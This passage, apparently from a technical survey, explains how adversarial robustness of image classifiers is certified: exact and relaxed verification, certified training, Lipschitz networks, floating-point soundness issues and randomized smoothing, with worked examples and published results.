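Bunzel mentions two robust models that beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and by 0.39 on ImageNet, but his figures include a third, a MeanSparse network that is 0.17 points ahead, also on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget. Both CIFAR-10 cases use proxy baselines, since every direct match there shows a loss of at least 0.84 points. The ImageNet case is a direct match, but the baselines for that dataset generally come from the architectures' original training recipes. Newer recipes give higher accuracy, so the gain may come from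 better training in general.

The same caution applies to the vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained. Its clean accuracy of 95.76% is a percentage point higher than that of the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench, but it had a newer architecture and 50 million generated images to learn from. Measuring how much accuracy it lost to adversarial training would require training the same transformer on the same images without the attacks.

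## Certificates computed from a network's weights

A certificate proves that a network's answer is stable near an input, which a failed attack cannot prove. To produce a certificate, a program uses the network's weights to calculate how far any allowed change to the input could move the scores, then checks that the movement is too small to change the answer.

### What a certifier takes in and returns

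A certifier takes a network, an input, and a threat model that fixes the norm and the budget. It returns "unknown", an adversarial example, or a proof that no allowed change alters the classification. A sound certifier's proofs are always right, and a complete certifier never returns "unknown" if it has enough time.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call these programs verifiers in *Lipschitz Thinking* and distinguish them from methods that return a radius within which the classification cannot change. A user can also find such a radius by running a complete verifier repeatedly, raising the budget after each proof and lowering it after each adversarial example.

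### Exact verification

Most networks in this field consist of units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. When the set of active units is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds the lowest margin between the correct class and a rival. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units.

The algorithm in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids trying most patterns of active and inactive units. It starts with a solution that may violate some of the ReLU rules and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when repairs to the same unit keep failing. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns,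 but the algorithm still proved several properties, for example that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The number of splits still grows exponentially in the worst case, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by turning a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, one unit computes

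$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. For each clause, the network computes a value y, which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up these values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. Deciding whether any allowed input produces this total is therefore the same as solving the formula.

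An algorithm that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and some trained networks are much easier to verify than others.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Faster certifiers give up completeness. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could take. Consider a network with two inputs and two units:

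$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 0.7$$

A network assigns an input to one class if its output f is positive and to the other if f is negative. At the input (0.5, 0.2), f is 0.3. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

1. The first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the sum x₁ + x₂ between 0.5 and 0.9.
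3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. Adding the two ranges and subtracting 0.7 gives an output between −0.1 and 0.7.

The lower bound is negative, so the certifier returns "unknown", even though the point is robust. Both units are active throughout the region, so f is 2x₁ − 0.7 there and its true minimum is 0.1. The interval calculation gave too low a bound because it treated the two units as independent. The difference is smallest when x₂ is 0.3 and the sum is smallest when x₂ is 0.1, but no single input has both values.

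### Linear relaxations and branch and bound

A better method records each unit's bounds as linear expressions in the inputs instead of as two numbers. In the example, the −x₂ from the first unit then cancels the +x₂ from the second, leaving 2x₁ − 0.7, which has the correct minimum of 0.1.

The difficulty comes from units that could be either active or inactive. Suppose that f is now the score of a rival class, that the correct class always scores 0.73, and that the attacker's budget is 0.2 per coordinate. A proof has to show that f stays below 0.73. The difference a = x₁ − x₂ can now be anything from −0.1 to 0.7, so the first unit's output has a bend in it. A linear relaxation replaces the bent function with a straight line that is never below it:

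$$\text{ReLU}(a) \le 0.875\,(a + 0.1)$$

With this substitution, f is at most 1.875x₁ + 0.125x₂ − 0.6125, which cannot exceed 0.75. Intervals would have given a bound of 1.1. The true maximum is 0.7, so the relaxation comes close but still fails.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem at the bend. If a is positive, f equals 2x₁ − 0.7, which is at most 0.7. If a is negative, f equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is at most 0.4. Both bounds are below 0.73, and the two cases cover every allowed input, so the proof is complete. In a larger network, the program computes relaxed bounds for each case and splits a case again only if its bounds are too loose to complete the proof. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a branch-and-bound method with no strategy for choosing which case to examine first.

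### The 2026 verification competition

Programs that combine the two techniques on graphics processors won the latest annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, from image recognition to aircraft control. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear relaxations without splitting, produced only 544 proofs, but it also ran without a graphics processor.

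Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the competition's thirteen entries returned at least one wrong result or left out a required counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. One set of test problems consists of 100 3-SAT formulas with known answers, converted into networks much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof. When entries disagree on other problems, the one that reports a violation has to produce the counterexample. Entries that report a proof don't yet have to supply it in a checkable form, so a mistake that every verifier shares could go unnoticed. The organisers name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

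Developers usually have to train a network with verification in mind for a verifier to succeed on most images, so a high score in the competition doesn't mean that verifiers can handle every image classifier. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tried to verify a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and obtained no proof for any of the first ten images.

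### Certified training

Adversarial training replaces the worst-case loss with the loss that an attack finds, which may be too low. Certified training uses a bound that may be too high. Interval bounds are a popular choice because they are cheap. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and offsets b have midpoints c and can vary by r in either direction, the outputs satisfy

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

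where |W| is W with every weight made positive. After each layer, the program applies ReLU to both ends of every range. At the output it takes the lowest possible score for the correct class relative to each rival, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

This loss also penalises the network for looseness in the bounds. In the small network above, the true minimum of f falls by 0.2 when the budget is 0.1, but the interval bound falls by 0.4. Training would treat the point as misclassified and change weights that were already good enough. Training can tighten the bounds by shrinking the weights and avoiding units whose effects cancel, but both changes limit how finely the network can tell images apart. The looseness grows with the budget and accumulates from layer to layer. If each of seven layers unnecessarily doubled the width of the ranges, the final range would be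 128 times too wide.

Tighter relaxations often give worse networks, according to Mao and colleagues, because the resulting loss changes too abruptly to optimize well. More successful methods keep the intervals but apply them less strictly. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around the worst input that an attack has found. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. Neither method's loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still sound because a separate verifier produces them after training.

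Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy was 91.27%.

| Training method | Budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Intervals only | 2/255 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
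| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| Intervals only | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than three points, and using MTL-IBP to make the network's robustness provable lowered it by about ten more. At 8/255, adversarial training lowered it by about 13 points and MTL-IBP by about 24 more. At this larger budget, MTL-IBP was no less robust under attack than the standard adversarial method, but the extra loss of clean accuracy provided a proof and almost no additional robustness.

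Better tuning recovers some of the loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically for the settings that gave each method its best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, SABR reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. They found that progress had stalled at 8/255, where well-tuned training with intervals alone, a method from 2018, reached 35.35% certified accuracy, about the same as its successors.

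Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are too high, because researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. When the team chose settings using separate images, every method did worse at 2/255. This makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

The competition report lists newer networks of the same type, with 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 57.19% and 35.49% at 8/255. A wider version trained for 2/255 had higher clean accuracy, 85.37%, but only 60.28% certified accuracy. The lower certified accuracy may partly reflect limited computing time, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the test images for this network. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

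### Lipschitz certificates

Another approach is to limit how fast a network's scores can change at all. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Ld. For a classifier with a single score f(x), whose sign decides the class, the answer cannot change within a radius of

$$r = \frac{|f(x)|}{L}$$

With several classes and the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. The factor of √2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises. Once L is known, computing a certificate takes a single run of the network. The certificate is a definite proof, whereas certificates from random noise hold only with high probability, as Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) explain in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

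The usual way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. In the small network above, the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the second by at most √2, so L is at most 2. The certified radius at (0.5, 0.2) is then 0.3/2 = 0.15. The radius is exact, because f reaches zero at (0.35, 0.2), which is 0.15 away.

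The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants usually overestimates the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Over many layers, this overestimate can make the certified radius too small to be useful.

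Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Each has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any product of them. Developers therefore build networks mostly from orthogonal layers. This is a severe restriction, because the scores can never change faster than the image does. Developers train the networks to separate the scores as widely as possible within that limit.

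### LipNeXt

Until recently, networks of this kind were small and performed poorly on ImageNet. Most earlier methods reconstructed orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices from unrestricted weights at every training step, which was slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal apart from small numerical errors. It corrects these errors after each pass through the data.

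LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, the operations that usually combine neighbouring pixels. The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them. It omits attention, the central operation in transformers, because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound.

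The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with radii in the ℓ2 norm. The last two networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
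| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii.

| Parameters | Radius (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

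At a radius of 1, the larger LipNeXt network's certified accuracy is eight points above the 14.2% of an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters. At 36/255, Hu and colleagues report a 3-point improvement over earlier work, but the lead over the best earlier result is half a point. That result, 40.7%, came from a network with only 86 million parameters, trained with the help of generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 57.0%, far below the 82.6% of the median ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison.

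Larger networks continue to do better, though the gains are modest. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network in four steps, each roughly doubling its parameters. Certified accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points at every step, from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped much less, and going from 64 to 128 layers slightly lowered certified accuracy. Larger networks also need enough data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger network did worse at the two larger radii.

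### Small radii and a fixed norm

These radii are small. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is less than a third of the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by only 0.65 of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

A certificate for one norm also guarantees little under another. In the two-input example, the radius of 0.15 covers every change of up to 0.1 per coordinate, because the corners of that square are only 0.141 away. For a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the corners of the allowed region are 1.74 away, more than four times the largest radius in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results. These certificates cover a rotation or a change of lighting only if the altered image is within the radius.

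*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the fixed-norm guarantee as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and argues that certification ends the contest between new defences and new attacks. This is true for changes within the certified radius, but attackers can make other changes. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that users may expect more from a "guarantee" than it provides, and they treat this mistaken confidence as a security risk in itself.

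A certificate proves that a network's answer is stable under small changes to the input, not that the answer is correct. Brau and colleagues note that when a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate can guarantee that it stays wrong for every small change. Certified accuracy doesn't show whether the answer on a new image is correct either, because it measures only how often answers were both stable and correct on similar images in the past.

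### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat the network as if it used exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that such differences can make verification unsound. It presents inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims, and networks built so that an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

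In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether Lipschitz certificates are cautious enough to remain valid despite rounding, using a certifier formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. For three normally trained image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, he searched around every certified test image and found no false certificates. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of about 0.0004 to 0.009. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in a 16-bit format with even fewer significant digits, so rounding deserves more attention if such a network also runs in that format.

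Murray got a different result when assuming that an adversary controls the weights. Such an adversary can produce a network of ordinary accuracy that gets false certificates for some ordinary test images at the usual radii. The certifier cannot detect the errors because the certificates are correct in exact arithmetic.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this, since rounding can shift the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds a separate allowance ρ for the most that rounding could change the margin anywhere within the radius. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin itself, the certifier accepts an input only if

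$$\text{margin} > L\varepsilon + \rho$$

This check takes milliseconds per image. It rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10. So far it applies only to fairly simple networks. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that carries out the check has no such proof.

The allowance also has to match how the network actually runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the order of operations can vary between machines and even runs, and that an attacker can design a network whose bad behaviour depends on that order. Verifying the network in high precision does not help if it later runs in low precision. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the usual file formats for networks omit many details a verifier needs.

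Rounding is mostly a technicality for a developer who certifies their own network. The bank that got its loan classifier from Snoogle cannot ignore it, because Snoogle chose the weights and could have chosen them to exploit rounding errors. The bank would need a certifier that is sound for the arithmetic its own computers use before it could rely on a certificate, even as protection against a hidden backdoor.

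## Randomized smoothing

Developers usually have to build or train a network specially to get useful certificates from its weights. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and doesn't analyse its weights. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the input can overturn it.

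### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The existing classifier f is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when independent, normally distributed noise η with standard deviation σ shifts every input value:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Lécuyer and colleagues introduced the method as a provable defence, but their guarantee was looser than it needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. Suppose f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p_A, and to each other class with probability at most p_B. If p_A is larger than p_B, g still answers A after any change with an ℓ2 length below

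$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 because 99% of standard normal values are below 2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or 1.16. With the same σ, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, the radius is only 0.13.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

With two classes, the proof needs to show that A keeps more than half of the votes. An attacker who changes x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The certifier knows A's share of the original cloud but not where in the cloud f answers A. The worst possible f answers A only on the side that the cloud is moving away from. Its region for A is then a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and A's share after the move is

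$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 1 lowers A's share to 63% at worst. A change of length 1.16 can lower it to 50%, so the guarantee covers only shorter changes.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without more information about f. For every change longer than the certified radius, some base classifier has the same vote shares around x but no longer gives A a majority at the changed input. The true radius for a particular network may still be much larger than the certified one. They constructed an example in which g gives the same answer everywhere, but the certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

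### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Label 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate, A.
2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A that has a probability of at most α, usually 0.001, of being too high.
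4. If the lower bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because A may have been the most common prediction in the first one partly by luck. The last step assumes that a single other class has all the remaining probability, which simplifies the formula for the radius.

If the classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies as A, the lower bound is about 98.9%. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then 1.145, slightly less than the 1.163 it would be if the probability were known to be 99%.

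The number of samples limits the radius even when every sample gets the same label. If all n samples agree, the lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/n). With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 1,000 samples give a radius of at most 1.23, and 100,000 give at most 1.91. A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million samples.

### How noise costs accuracy

A larger σ allows larger certified radii but makes the image harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts each pixel value by half the range from black to white. The noise's ℓ2 length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 28, over fourteen times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify.

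Ordinary networks classify such images poorly. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at this noise level. It classified 8.4% of the test images correctly, which is worse than guessing, compared with 63.4% for a network trained on noisy images. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a useful radius requires one that works well under noise.

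Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier at the noise level they later used for voting. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with ℓ2 radii.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
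| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros occur because the number of samples is limited. At σ = 0.25, for example, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.95.

### Removing the noise before classifying

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoids training a special classifier by using an existing diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy and an existing classifier to label the result. The two models together count as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. The method resembles diffusion purification, but its certificates don't depend on the quality of any attack.

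A diffusion model learns to recover an image x at many noise levels from inputs of the form √a·x plus noise of variance 1 − a. To match this form, Carlini and colleagues chose the level at which (1 − a)/a equals σ², measured on the model's pixel scale, and multiplied each noisy copy by √a. They ran the model only once per copy. Denoising in many small steps, as is usual, produced sharper images but often added details from a different class.

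The next table compares the results on ImageNet. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used has 88.6% accuracy without any noise.

| Method | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
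| Carlini and colleagues | 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% |

Smoothing thus lowered the classifier's clean accuracy by about 6 points at the lowest noise level and 29 at the highest. Under heavy noise, even a single denoising step can produce features of the wrong class. At a radius of 3, the method certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

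These figures are far above those of LipNeXt, whose larger network had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Part of the difference comes from data, because Carlini and colleagues' classifier was trained on more images than ImageNet contains. But on CIFAR-10, a version that used no outside images still had 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt's best result was 55.8% at a smaller radius, 0.42. LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 92.7% compared with 85.9%.

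In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to classify noisy images directly. They report that its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 5.3% higher on average than that of diffusion-based methods, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii. The model also needed about 85 times less computation.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

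Some images can tolerate more noise than others, so choosing σ separately for each image is a natural improvement. But an attacker's change to the image could also change σ. The votes before and after the attack would then come from different noise distributions, and the theorem would no longer apply.

Sun and colleagues solve this with two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses a noise level from a short list, and the usual procedure certifies that this choice is stable within some radius. The second classifies the image at the chosen level and gets its own certified radius. The whole system is certified within the smaller of the two radii. The proof works because σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a class's share of the votes, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when σ is fixed. Each classifier gets half of the allowed failure probability, which hardly reduces the radius. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image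 took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

The ImageNet results compare this system, with a fine-tuned classifier, with Carlini and colleagues' method at fixed noise levels.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
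| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At every radius in the table, one of the fixed levels does better than the adaptive system. But the adaptive system, which chooses σ for each image, performs reasonably well at all of these radii, and neither fixed level does. Someone who cares about only one radius would do better to tune a fixed level for it.

### What the certificate covers

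A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. If someone changed f's answer only at the exact image x, the vote would stay the same, because random noise has zero probability of landing on x. f can therefore be wrong about x, or have adversarial examples very close to it, while g has a large certified radius there. Users get the protection only if they take a vote for every prediction.

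Predictions need fewer votes than certificates do. Cohen and colleagues tested predictions on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, using a system that abstained when the vote was too close. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system classified 65% of images correctly and 23% incorrectly, and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, a prediction took 15 seconds, and the figures were 69%, 30% and 1%. An attacker can force abstentions inside the certified radius by making the vote nearly even.

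A smoothing certificate, like one computed from a network's weights, guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. Many of the 30% of images that the system got wrong could therefore have valid certificates.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. With α = 0.001, up to one in a thousand certification attempts may return a radius that is too large. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unacceptable for security-critical uses and object that lowering it takes many more samples. For unanimous votes, however, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a billion requires only three times as many samples for the same radius. With the original 100,000 samples and σ = 0.5, the radius would shrink from 1.91 to 1.77. A low α matters most when an attacker can submit many variants of an input, since each attempt is another chance of a false certificate.

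### Reducing the number of evaluations

The main practical obstacle is computation. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics processor, so all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours.

Stopping the sampling once more votes would hardly change the radius saves time, and it is safe if the statistical bounds allow for early stopping. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a 2024 method by Voracek that does this cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost no change in certified accuracy.

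In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict the vote shares from the unmodified image. A certificate then takes one evaluation instead of 10,000, but the guarantee is weaker because it relies on predicted votes. They measured on separate images how much this network overestimates the winning share, and subtracted a fixed allowance from its predictions. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 70.26% of images correctly at some positive radius, compared with 70.88% for sampling. After about 50,000 images, it had saved as much computation as was needed to prepare the second network.

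However, both figures allow a failure probability of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the images used to set the allowance, but an attacker's inputs may not. Users receive the second network's answers instead of the result of a vote. That network is an ordinary classifier and may have adversarial examples even where the smoothed classifier is stable.

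Lin and colleagues replace the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculate how noise would spread its scores. This takes 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet, and on a Raspberry Pi it was up to 494 times faster than sampling. But the resulting bound applies to the approximation, so its radii are not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the method gives 85.4% accuracy at radius zero, while actual votes over noisy copies give 8.4%.

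Discarding the noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure can also invalidate a certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, by Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), gives a simple example. The input is a single number, σ is 1, the label is the number's sign, and the system discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1. At −0.1, the negative class gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, which would give a certified radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. The correct calculation divides each class's votes by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones. The shares are then 18.4% for the negative class and 13.6% for the positive class, and the theorem's formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a published system.

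### ℓ∞ changes and dimension

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives weak certificates for ℓ∞ changes. Cohen and colleagues proved that the changes it can certify from vote shares alone form exactly an ℓ2 ball. An attacker who can change each of d values by ε can make a change of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The system of Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of test images at a radius of 1.75, while the MTL-IBP network, trained for ℓ∞ certificates, certified 35.41% at 8/255. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so covering a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of about 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 1.6, more than one and a half times the range from black to white.

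Higher resolution partly makes up for this, because a larger picture of the same scene can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the noise, so doubling a picture's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the ℓ2 radius. Since √d doubles too, the ℓ∞ budget stays the same instead of shrinking. On ImageNet, averaging 7×7 blocks would reduce noise of σ = 1.6 to 0.23, but the classifier would then have to pick the same one of 1,000 classes almost every time from a 32×32 thumbnail.

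Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give similar guarantees for other norms. Blum and colleagues argued in 2020 that smoothing may be unable to provide ℓ∞ certificates for high-dimensional images.

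## Whether robustness and accuracy conflict in principle

Adversarial training, certified training and randomized smoothing all lower accuracy on unmodified images. This may be a flaw in the methods, or it may be impossible for any classifier to be both highly accurate and robust. Theorists have proved that the two goals conflict in several artificial tasks. Depending on the task, the cause is the data, the kind of classifier, the number of training examples or the amount of computation.

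### A distribution that forces a choice

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features are each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label y 50.8% of the time. The average of all of them has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 0.01. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can move every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. The average then has mean −0.02y, and its sign is right only 2.3% of the time. The same attack cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

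| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination of both | 99.2% | 9.8% |

The best combination is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on clean data from this distribution. More training data would only bring an ordinary learner closer to it, and therefore closer to 9.8% robust accuracy.

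Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this choice. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has, for any budget of at least 2η,

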